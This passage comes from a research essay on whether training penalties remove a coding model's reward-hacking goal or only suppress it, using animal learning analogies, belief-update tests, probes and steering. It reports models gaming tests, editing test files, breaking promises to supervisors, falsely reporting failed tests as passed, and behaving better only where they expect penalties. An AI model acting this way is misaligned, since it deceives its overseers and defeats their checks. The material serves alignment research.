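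Larger models showed a smaller gap in a therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84). The correlation reversed to +0.81 when the model was a general assistant advising people about risky choices, and it was +0.72 for political questions. Model size therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will learn this kind of selective behavior. The gap is ambiguous in the same way as a warning about hidden tests, since a model could respond to a user's phrasing out of habit or because it predicts what that user will reward. Eshuijs and colleagues studied how exploitation develops, so their main comparisons do not show how a later penalty would affect it.

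### An explicit penalty that carried over

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained with an explicit penalty. Each task gave a small Qwen model useful work to do and a stated limit, such as a maximum number of requests to an outside service. Exceeding the limit let the model complete more work and earn more reward. One version trained on this reward alone. Another lost one point whenever the record of its actions contained a violation.

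Such a penalty works only if it is larger than the advantage of breaking the rule. If the best violation earns a reward of 1.0 and the best honest attempt earns 0.7, the penalty must exceed 0.3. On the request-limit task, the original model broke the limit in 27.1% of attempts. Training on task reward raised this to 75.0%, and training with the penalty lowered it to 8.3%.

The penalty also reduced violations in kinds of work it had never covered. In one comparison, Shen trained both versions only on repairing and certifying software, then tested them on allocating resources under a spending limit. The version trained on task reward broke the limit profitably in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 27.4% for the penalized version. In another comparison, both versions trained on resource limits and then had to publish work after the rules about supporting evidence changed. Both did all of the required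 work, but the task-reward version completed 53.1% of tasks without a violation, compared with 89.1% for the penalized version.

In log-odds, the gap between the two versions is about 3.5 on the request-limit task and about 2.0 on the changing-evidence task, a rough ratio of 0.57. This is not quite a transfer ratio, because it compares two training histories instead of one model before and after a penalty, and the two gaps may come from different training runs. Still, it suggests that a substantial part of a penalty's effect can carry over to fairly different work. When Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the rules, the penalty only partly reduced the violations.

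The transfer could come from a corrected goal or, since every task spelled out its rules, from a general habit of checking stated limits. A model that still had the goal of doing extra work but expected violations to reduce its reward would also behave better in all of these tasks.

Shen did vary the permissions, and when the limit was higher, the penalized model lawfully used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service. But a higher limit makes the action acceptable, whereas the "not expected" conditions need an action that remains forbidden and is unlikely to be penalized. Researchers could keep Shen's original limit and tell the model that nobody records its requests. A model that had learned to respect the limit would still stay within it, while one that avoids only penalties would exceed it.

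### Renewal in animals

A suppressed response can return in a different place. Mark Bouton and colleagues taught rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, then suppressed the pressing in a second chamber by stopping the food (extinction) or, in later experiments, by shocking the rats when they pressed (punishment). The rats pressed the lever again when they were returned to the first chamber. Some of the pressing also returned in a third chamber, where they had received neither food nor shocks. This effect, called renewal, suggests that extinction and punishment add new learning that depends on the surroundings, while much of the original learning survives.

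Renewal in rats is a good reason to test a penalized model both in the context where it first learned the proxy and in a new one. But a neural network may not behave like a rat, because a gradient step can directly weaken the parameters that produced a response, and behavior-compatible training sometimes removes a response that nobody penalized. Even if a model did show renewal, researchers couldn't conclude from that alone whether it had context-bound habits or a single goal. A rat might press again because its restraint was tied to the sights and smells of the second chamber, or because it expects shocks only there.

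## Does behavior change when only the model's beliefs about penalties change?

To find out whether a punished rat is holding back out of habit or because it expects shocks, experimenters change what the rat knows about an action's consequences without letting it learn anything new by performing the action. The same approach works for a model. If the model chooses an action by planning, its choice should change as soon as it learns that the consequences have changed, whereas a habit should stay the same until new rewards or penalties change it.

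In the toy model, this test isolates a single term. If the goal g and the habit w(c) stay fixed, the log-odds of the proxy change by

Δz(c) = −b · Δp(c)

With the earlier numbers, if a model has kept its goal and stops expecting penalties in A, the share of short functions it hard-codes goes from 12% back to 88%. If the model has only lost a habit, b is close to zero, and the same change in belief leaves the rate at 12%.

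### Devaluing a rat's food

The classic version of this test is in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food by injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after they ate it. They gave a control group an aversion to the free food in the same way.

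Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. If it had, they could have learned directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and a later check found the two aversions about equally strong. The rats must have remembered which food the lever produced and taken its new value into account.

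Adams later found that rats' response to devaluation depends on how long they were trained. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that after moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want, but after very long training they keep pressing. Many later experiments replicated the finding.

Long training doesn't always have this effect, though. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. They still responded to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to form a habit in other procedures. The rats did form a habit when every tone brought a reward, but not when only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward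 becomes predictable.

Habits are even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people practiced pressing a key for rewards, and then pressing began to make rewards less likely. Those with three days of practice reduced their pressing just as much as those with less practice. So even if training rewarded a coding model thousands of times for gaming tests, that alone doesn't show that it games them out of habit.

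### Changing the coding model's beliefs

The test for the coding model begins after the penalty phase. The researchers choose two project names, say Larch and Maple, that never appeared in the model's earlier training, and put one of them at the top of every test task. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on invented memos, guides and articles about how the two projects handle code. According to these documents, nobody scores or reviews Larch code, while Maple code has to pass hidden tests and gets a low score if it contains hard-coded answers. They fine-tune a second copy on the same documents with the names swapped, so any effect of the names averages out.

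Neither project's name has ever appeared with a penalty. If the penalty phase also never mentioned hidden tests, a habit of writing honest code after certain words can't easily explain a difference in behavior between the projects.

The documents should describe only how people treat the code, because a model could imitate descriptions of how other models behave. They should make clear that users of both projects want general code. Otherwise, the model might infer that hard-coded answers are welcome in Larch and write them to be helpful. Larch code should be unscored, rather than scored on the visible tests, to separate pursuit of the proxy from a desire for high scores.

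Next, both copies write short functions (A) and repair large programs (B) in each project, with no rewards and no further training. The toy model predicts these rates of gaming the tests:

| Hypothesis | A, unscored project | A, penalized project | B, unscored project | B, penalized project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | 12% | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Corrected goal | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
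| Retained goal | 88% | 12% | 88% | 12% |

The researchers also need a control. Another copy of the model reads the same number of documents about an equally prominent difference between the projects that has nothing to do with penalties, such as which department pays for each one. If this copy also games tests more in one project, the documents are affecting behavior through something other than beliefs about penalties.

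Lastly, the researchers have to check that the model uses the belief. They can show it two flawed programs, one from each project, and ask which it would fix first to avoid a low score. The model should choose the Maple program, even though the question doesn't mention hidden tests. This is a better check than asking how Maple scores code, which the model could answer just by repeating the documents.

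### Whose preferences does a model follow?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports the closest experiment so far. The researchers wanted to know how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

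The experiments used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to teach beliefs about the grader's preference, because a capable model might not believe a preference stated in the prompt or might recognize a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user.

The beliefs were about harmless choices in Python code: whether to use single or double quotes, write a loop or a more compact list comprehension, and catch errors or let the program fail. The documents attributed preferences about these choices to the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws.

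Their first version, which described only one party's preference, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that leadership would want to comply, and started writing comprehensions. The final version sets two parties against each other. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers feature f and the other party prefers the alternative. The second copy's documents reverse this. The measure is

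Δ_f = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(other party prefers f)

where R is the rate at which the copy uses f, and logit converts a rate to log-odds. Both copies read about both features, so the gap depends on who prefers what. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other party.

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They first told the model whom to please and kept the attempts in which it did. The model then rewrote its reasoning as though pleasing that party were its own goal, and the researchers trained it on the result.

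On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three versions. The grader-pleasing version, for example, used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed. Across four sets of tasks, the method also identified the right target for the grader and leadership versions, but the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader over the user on three of the four.

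Højmark and colleagues think this model had learned its target least well, and the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader. Training had moved it toward the user, but not always far enough to change the sign of the gap. This is a reason to compare any belief effect in the coding model with the effect in a copy that never had the proxy.

### What the method found in OpenAI's o3

The researchers next examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over every other party as training went on, while preferences among the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and a promise-keeping task, but results on two other sets were mixed.

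They also tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than its choice of quotation marks. The model promises a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the work. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and others described the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, a gap of about 4.2 in log-odds. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of about 0.75. A task about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

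Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than it originally did. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest overall. If they had compared the results only with the original model, some of this side effect would have looked like a response to the grader.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied two more models that had learned to cheat by editing test files during reinforcement learning. On the choice between comprehensions and loops in short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models had probably learned more than a habit of editing test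 files.

These results show that changing a model's beliefs about scoring can greatly change its behavior without any new reward. They don't show why a model follows its grader. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake or use that approval to protect another goal, and both count as reward-seeking under this method. The researchers also didn't first penalize a known proxy and then test whether the model pursued it again.

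A penalty might also create some of the sensitivity that the test measures. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can amplify behavior that depends on oversight even when the reward does not favor it. Researchers should therefore run the belief test on the coding model before and after training with the penalty.

### An implanted belief can be shallow

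In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) give a reason to be cautious about beliefs taught through documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as an acceptable way to help developers find those flaws. The model appeared to believe this. It approved of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more favorably.

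The researchers then rewarded the model for cheating on coding problems with incorrect tests. In this setting, inoculation prompting kept the cheating from making the model misaligned more broadly, but the documents did not. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without them. The documents had already raised misalignment on one test before the models learned to cheat, but the two groups' scores remained apart when the researchers excluded that test.

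A second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, did work as intended. The original model didn't seem to make this connection. A model trained on the documents used this kind of moral reasoning much more often after it learned to cheat. Neither the documents nor the cheating had a comparable effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. However, they tested only one model, and reward hacking may have unusually strong links to misconduct in models' training text.

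Jose and Stastny's work is an indirect warning for the coding model, because they studied how a belief affects later training rather than whether a model acts on it immediately. Still, the contrast supports using new project names, because a fact about an unfamiliar project doesn't have to override what the model learned in the penalty phase, unlike the claim that short functions no longer bring penalties.

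### Why a null result is weak evidence against a single goal

If the coding model writes honest functions in both projects after reading the documents, it may have no goal of passing tests, or it may have that goal but not be using the new belief. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues' models often answered questions about the documents correctly but didn't apply the information in tasks. Even after the researchers changed the training to make the beliefs more prominent, the models still seldom recalled them in some settings. The researchers warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set of documents was poor.

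Research on devaluation has had the same problem. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) taught 107 people to press keys for two rewards, then made one of the rewards cost them money. Most people pressed much less for that reward, but 36 changed less, which could have seemed like habit. That group also rated the costly reward as more pleasant, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the instructions and still wanted it. Data from two earlier studies showed a similar relationship. For the coding model, averaging a belief check over many copies could hide the few that never acquired the new belief, so the researchers should check each copy separately.

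An animal may also need to experience a reward again before a change in the reward's value affects all its actions. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, then made them ill. The rats immediately performed the second action less, but they cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. A coding model might likewise use a belief about penalties at the last step, when it submits its code, but not while it plans the program.

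The goal may also affect behavior only in some contexts. Bouton's group trained rats briefly in one chamber and then at length in another, and devalued the food in both. The rats kept pressing the lever out of habit in the second chamber but pressed less in the first. In a similar experiment, devaluation also reduced pressing in a chamber where the rats had never pressed the lever before. If long practice made writing honest short functions a habit for the coding model, a belief test in A alone could miss a goal that still guided its repairs.

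Invented numbers illustrate how much these problems matter. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a retained goal, and the documents would visibly change behavior in half of the models that have one. Suppose also that 5% of the other models would show a change by chance. Seeing a change would then raise the probability of a retained goal from 50% to 91%, but seeing none would lower it only to 34%.

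A null result would be more informative if the researchers first tried the documents on models built to game tests only where they expect no penalty. If 95% of those models changed their behavior, seeing no change in the coding model would lower the probability that it has such a goal to 5%, assuming that models with a natural goal respond as readily as models with an implanted one.

### Planning within a single context

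A large belief effect is compatible with the contextual view. Turner's juice shard eventually learns to plan, and a shard for passing tests could use beliefs about penalties in the same way. Højmark and colleagues themselves describe reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task but not others.

A coding model might therefore plan around penalties when writing short functions but repair programs out of habit. It would hard-code answers in 88% of unscored functions and 12% of penalized ones, but would game 88% of repairs in both the unscored and the penalized project. If it had a separate planning shard for repairs, though, all four rates would match those of a model that had retained a single goal.

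Researchers can tell two local planners from one goal by making passing tests in one context prevent the model from passing tests in the other. Each session in an unscored project could have the model write a short function and then do a repair. The function has three visible tests that contradict the user's instructions, so the model can pass them only by hard-coding the answers. The repair has 20 tests. One copy of the model learns from documents that hard-coding answers in the function ends the session before the repair's tests run, while another learns that the session always continues.

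A model whose only goal is to pass tests should give up the three tests to reach the other 20, then game the repair if necessary. A planner concerned only with short functions should hard-code the answers in both copies. The researchers should keep the repair out of the prompt until the function is finished, because cues from the repair might activate the repair shard too early.

If hard-coding fell from 88% to 20% in the copy that expected the session to end, and that copy then patched the tested inputs in the repair, separate local planners would explain the results poorly. If hard-coding stayed at 88% even though the model could correctly predict that the session would end, that would be evidence against a single goal, with the usual caveats about null results. A defender of the contextual view could attribute the drop to one shard that had grown to cover both kinds of task, but such a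 shard would respond to a penalty much as a unified goal would.

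## Can probes show whether the proxy's representation survived the penalty?

A belief test can miss a goal that the model isn't currently acting on. Researchers with access to the coding model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Comparing the activations before and after the penalty might show whether training weakened whatever produced the test-gaming.

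### Reading, adding and copying activations

At any layer and position in the text, the activations form a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as what the model will do next. To build one for the coding model, researchers could run it many times on tasks that it games about half the time and save h just before it starts writing code. If they waited any longer, the probe could simply read the trick off the page. The simplest probe uses the direction from the average honest run to the average gamed one:

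u = mean(h | gamed) − mean(h | honest)

Both averages should come from the same tasks, so that u doesn't pick up differences between tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) builds a similar direction from stretches of a coding agent's work in which it either hacked or declined to. The readings were especially volatile shortly before a hack, so a brief peak may predict hacking better than an average.

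A probe finds only a correlation. Steering tests whether the direction affects behavior, by adding a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + α · u

If adding u makes the coding model hard-code answers more often and subtracting it has the opposite effect, u influences the behavior. Researchers can also remove the direction, which sets the component of h along u to zero and leaves the rest alone:

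h′ = h − (u · h) u / ‖u‖²

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, as in some of the edits to the maze-solving network. Researchers could save activations from when the coding model is about to hard-code five dates, then insert them when it is about to write a genuine currency converter. If it hard-codes the currency answers instead, the copied activations carried something like a decision to game the tests, rather than a particular list of dates.

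*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) used patching to look for goals in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. The prompts listed the steps of a program, such as checking a list for palindromes. The outputs of 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier text, encoded the step the model was about to carry out. When the researchers copied these outputs from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time.

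A model can therefore represent a goal separately from the code that achieves it, as the unified-goal view requires. But these goals came from the prompt, and the model seemed to keep rereading them. When the researchers changed what 250 attention heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different step about 94% of the time. The coding model's prompts contain no instruction to get a clean test report by any means, so a goal like that would have to come from its weights.

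### Measuring before and after the penalty

The researchers first find a direction u_A from short functions (A) and another, u_B, from repairs to large programs (B). They test each on new tasks and compare it with random directions of the same length. They also need to limit the steering strength. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions at strengths that have the same side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction looks more effective merely because it disturbs the model more.

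Next, they test each direction in the other context. If u_A raises the log-odds of gaming in B nearly as much as u_B does, the two contexts share a direction for practical purposes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Steering along one direction strongly changed the corresponding behavior and left the other two nearly unchanged. The same pattern in the coding model would favor separate habits even before anyone applied a penalty.

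The angle between two directions is a less reliable guide. The steering direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) overlapped almost equally with the activations for sycophantic agreement and for factual agreement, but strong steering reduced sycophantic agreement to 9% and left factual agreement at 72%.

The researchers then apply the penalty in A only and repeat the measurements in both contexts. The copies that had unrelated training or honest practice go through the same measurements. Suppose a model that never had the proxy games 3% of tasks, or −3.5 in log-odds, and that the proxy direction originally adds 5.5 in each context, which brings the rate to 88%. The penalty lowers the rate in A to 12%, or −2. The hypotheses then predict the following (all numbers invented):

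| Measurement | Separate habits | Corrected goal | Retained goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions before the penalty | Partly separate | One shared | One shared |
| Probe reading after the penalty | Weaker in A only | Weaker in both | Unchanged in both |
| Fall in log-odds in A when the direction is removed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Fall in log-odds in B when the direction is removed | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
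| Gaming in A when the model's estimate of the penalty is lowered | 12% | 12% | 88% |

The last row tests what the model combines with a retained goal. The goal still adds 5.5 in A, but the expected penalty now subtracts 4. Researchers could find a direction for expected penalties by comparing Larch and Maple tasks from the belief test, then subtract it from the model's activations while it writes short functions. If gaming returned to 88% while the proxy direction stayed the same, the model had probably been weighing the proxy against the expected penalty. A reflex that blocks gaming whenever the expected penalty is high would give the same result, although the line between such a reflex and simple planning is hard to draw.

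Counting gamed programs would be a poor way to fill in the third row because it would take many runs to tell the two hypotheses apart. Removing the direction would lower the rate in A from 12% to 3% under separate habits and to about 0.06% under a retained goal. The researchers could instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to two fixed programs, one gamed and one honest. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) use a similar preference score in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, subtracting the average log-probability per token of a good answer from that of a bad one. They warn that this score does not directly measure what a model writes when it generates freely, so the coding experiment would need both measures.

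Adding the direction is less informative than removing it. If later layers respond to the direction as they did before the penalty, adding enough of it to raise the log-odds of gaming by 4 brings gaming in A back to 88% under all three hypotheses. If the penalty weakened that response, the same addition has less effect. The effect is weaker only in A if the model learned separate habits, and in both contexts if it has a corrected goal.

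Steering can also produce behavior that a model never learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracted a small set of directions from a model as it read identical answers attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker. Adding these directions to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%. A random addition of the same size had no such effect. Researchers should therefore steer the copy that never had the proxy with equal strength. If that copy also starts gaming tests, then restoring the behavior in the penalized model by steering is little evidence that a goal survived.

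### Shared directions behind emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence on shared directions comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) examined this effect in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

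From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked 1,000 whose activity had increased after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whether the training data concerned health, law, cars or code.

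The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the behavioral test still found no misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, with steering on single features producing misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Haseeb and Tahir recount that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models that had been through separate fine-tuning, and could suppress misalignment across models. They then asked whether such models also share components. Their three versions of a small Qwen model had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Three attention heads ranked among the top five in every version. The researchers replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model:

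| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one version to another recovered between 59% and 119% of their effect on the preference score. The final tests used only nine prompts and compared contexts across models, whereas the coding experiment would compare them within one model. Still, the results make it plausible that quite different training can strengthen the same internal components.

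Shared machinery can coexist with local differences. Wang and colleagues found that different training data activated different mixtures of features, and that steering with different features led to different kinds of misconduct. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for example, produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. This looks more like a combination of g and w(c) than either one alone. A persona is also a way of behaving, and a model can have one without trying to bring about any outcome.

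### A shared direction may be something other than a goal

One concept can trigger several separate habits. *Breaking Bad* (2026) examines a direction that tracks whether a task is going badly. On one coding task with a baseline hack rate of 41%, adding this direction raised the rate to 75%, and doubling its strength raised it to 87%. Overly strong steering could make the model overlook failures. In 13 of 20 episodes, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after tool output showed that the test had failed.

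A coding model might similarly store answers in A and patch inputs in B because the same internal signal of failure triggers both habits. The two contexts would then share a direction that strongly affects behavior, without sharing a goal. A penalty could stop that direction from triggering the habit in A but leave its effect in B unchanged. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the direction also affects honest work, such as how soon the model gives up on a difficult function.

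Even a coding model with a corrected goal has to recognize hard-coding to avoid it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) shows that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from the decision to refuse it. The two can be read at different positions in the text, and in one task, steering with their directions had opposite effects. A coding model may likewise represent whether code would game the tests separately from the decision to write it.

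Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a case close to the coding model, in which two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, could rewrite the tests that scored their code. They derived a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences about other situations, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem. This direction separated hacked attempts from the rest with a score of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Control directions for traits such as wordiness and formality scored 51 to 57.

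The average reading along this direction rose with the hacking rate. But when the researchers extracted the direction again from the models that had learned to hack, its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. The models already represented the concept of a shortcut before they learned to hack, and that representation barely changed. So finding the direction intact after a penalty would show only that the model still represented the concept.

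Wu and Tang also used the direction in a training penalty, reducing the reward for attempts with above-average shortcut readings. Phi-4-mini then hacked in 24.9% of test attempts, compared with 99.9% when trained without the penalty. For Llama, the rates were 15.1% and 78.9%. These rates don't show whether the shortcut direction would still cause hacking in the penalized models. The penalty also ran from the start of training, so it mostly prevented a habit from forming rather than correcting an existing one.

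### When the measurements disagree

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work by Genadi and colleagues in which probes could detect sycophancy in several parts of a model, but steering worked only through a few attention heads in the middle layers. Steering failed along the directions that probes had found in the main stream of activations.

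*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) describes a steering direction that could control sycophancy but captured only part of the internal state that made the model sycophantic under ordinary prompts. If a penalty weakened such a direction in the coding model, the rest of the mechanism might still be intact.

A powerful probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests for this by varying the size of probes that predict a model's moves in a navigation task. A two-layer probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A coding probe could similarly learn which tasks models tend to game. Researchers should train an identical probe on activations from the copy that never had the proxy. If that probe predicts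 the original model's gaming equally well, the prediction comes from the tasks rather than from a representation of the proxy.

Fine-tuning can also rotate a representation so that the old probe no longer fits it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful answers as training went on, although the activations for harmful and harmless answers remained separable. Probes refitted throughout training turned by up to about 90 degrees. Someone using only the fixed probe might have concluded that the representation was gone. The model was trained directly against the probes, so an ordinary penalty might cause much less rotation.

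Other results suggest that directions often partly survive. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the base version 28% of the gain it got from vectors trained on the base version itself. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty direction taken from the model before this training reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the steering method. The paper concludes that the direction had not rotated, but the partial recovery seems compatible with some rotation.

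The remedy is to fit new probes after the penalty and test the old and new directions side by side. Fitting new probes requires enough gamed programs in A, which is a reason to stop the penalty when the gaming rate falls to 12% instead of continuing until gaming nearly disappears.

A direction may also have backups. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 122 heads from reading the task, the model still carried out most steps, but its performance fell sharply when they blocked 250. Similarly, in the emergent-misalignment experiment, removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, although the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being taught. So if removing u_A has little effect on the coding model, the goal may still be producing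 the behavior through a different mechanism.

### What corrective training leaves behind

Two older studies suggested that fine-tuning often bypasses a mechanism instead of deleting it. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) concluded in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities and rarely changes the abilities. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied models trained by direct preference optimization to produce less toxic text. They attributed the drop in toxicity mainly to weight changes in earlier layers that made certain toxic neurons less active.

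*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later showed that this explanation was incomplete. Giving the toxic neurons in each original model their post-training activations produced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. A researcher who had found these neurons intact might have thought the toxicity was merely hidden, when most of the change had happened elsewhere in the model.

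Retraining on good examples can also affect the shared and local parts of a behavior differently. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Training on the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but by the end of the longer training run, the health-advice model was more likely to write insecure code than the secure-code model. The researchers suggest that good examples from another subject mostly suppress the wider misalignment, while examples from the original subject do more to reverse the original training. However, *Conditional misalignment* found that code-like prompts can still bring misalignment back after such retraining.

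The persona experiment includes a more direct test of suppression. The researcher edited a model's weights to clear the persona directions, then measured how strong a push would bring misalignment back. The edited model responded to the same strength of push as the unedited model, though it should have needed a stronger one if the edit had removed the mechanism. About 97% of the persona representation had formed again inside the space that the edit was meant to clear. Researchers could run the same test on the penalized coding model and compare it with the copy that never had the proxy.

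A mechanism may remain intact but no longer control behavior. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), models had a steering direction built into their weights, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes brought back their original behavior even though the weight edit remained. The paper does not test whether the direction still influenced the recovered behavior, and the coding experiment would need that kind of test.

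### Recovering a goal without being told what it is

These methods assume that researchers know which proxy to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked teams without this knowledge to find the hidden objective of the original version of the model that exploits reward-model biases. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. This shows that auditors can sometimes discover an implanted objective, but not that they could tell whether a penalty had corrected it.

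A blind test with the coding models could address that. The organizers would penalize the habits model and the single-aim model in A, give auditors unlabeled copies, and ask which copies still had a working goal in B. The organizers would first have to confirm that the implanted behaviors were present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their documented behavior often enough to pass. If an auditor had found no sign of a goal in one of the other six, that finding might have been correct.

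## What does the speed of relearning reveal?

A penalty can stop a behavior and still leave behind most of what produced it. Researchers can look for what is left by teaching the behavior again and counting how much training it takes. Relearning savings are the share of that training that the model skips:

S = 1 − n(relearn) / n(new)

Here n(relearn) is the number of examples needed to bring the penalized model back to a chosen proxy rate, and n(new) is the number needed to bring a model that never had the proxy to the same rate. Suppose the model that never had the proxy needs 2,000 examples of gamed short functions (context A) before it games half of all new ones, while the penalized model needs 400. Then S = 1 − 400/2,000 = 0.8. If S is 0, the earlier learning gave no advantage. If S is negative, the penalized model needs more examples than the model that never had the proxy.

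Some savings can come just from a difference in starting rates. If the penalty stops at a proxy rate of 12% and the never-trained copy games 3% of tasks, the penalized model has to rise by 2 in log-odds to reach 50%, and the never-trained copy by 3.5. S would then be 0.43 even if each example moved both models by the same amount. The probe measurements work best on a model penalized down to 12%, but the relearning test should use a later checkpoint, at 3%, to match the never-trained copy.

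A suppressed habit and a retained goal can both return quickly, so S = 0.8 shows that something useful survived, but not whether it was the habit or the goal.

### Teaching the proxy again in one context

A better test also measures the proxy in a context where it isn't retaught. The researchers penalize the proxy in short functions (A) and repairs to large programs (B) until it is gone from both. They then teach it again in A only and measure it in B. They give the never-trained copy the same lessons in A, because some of what any model learns about short functions will spread to repairs.

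Suppose that each model starts at 3% in both contexts and learns until it games half of the short functions, and that this raises the never-trained copy's rate in B to 8%. If every penalized model needs 400 examples, their savings are identical, but their rates in B could differ (all numbers invented):

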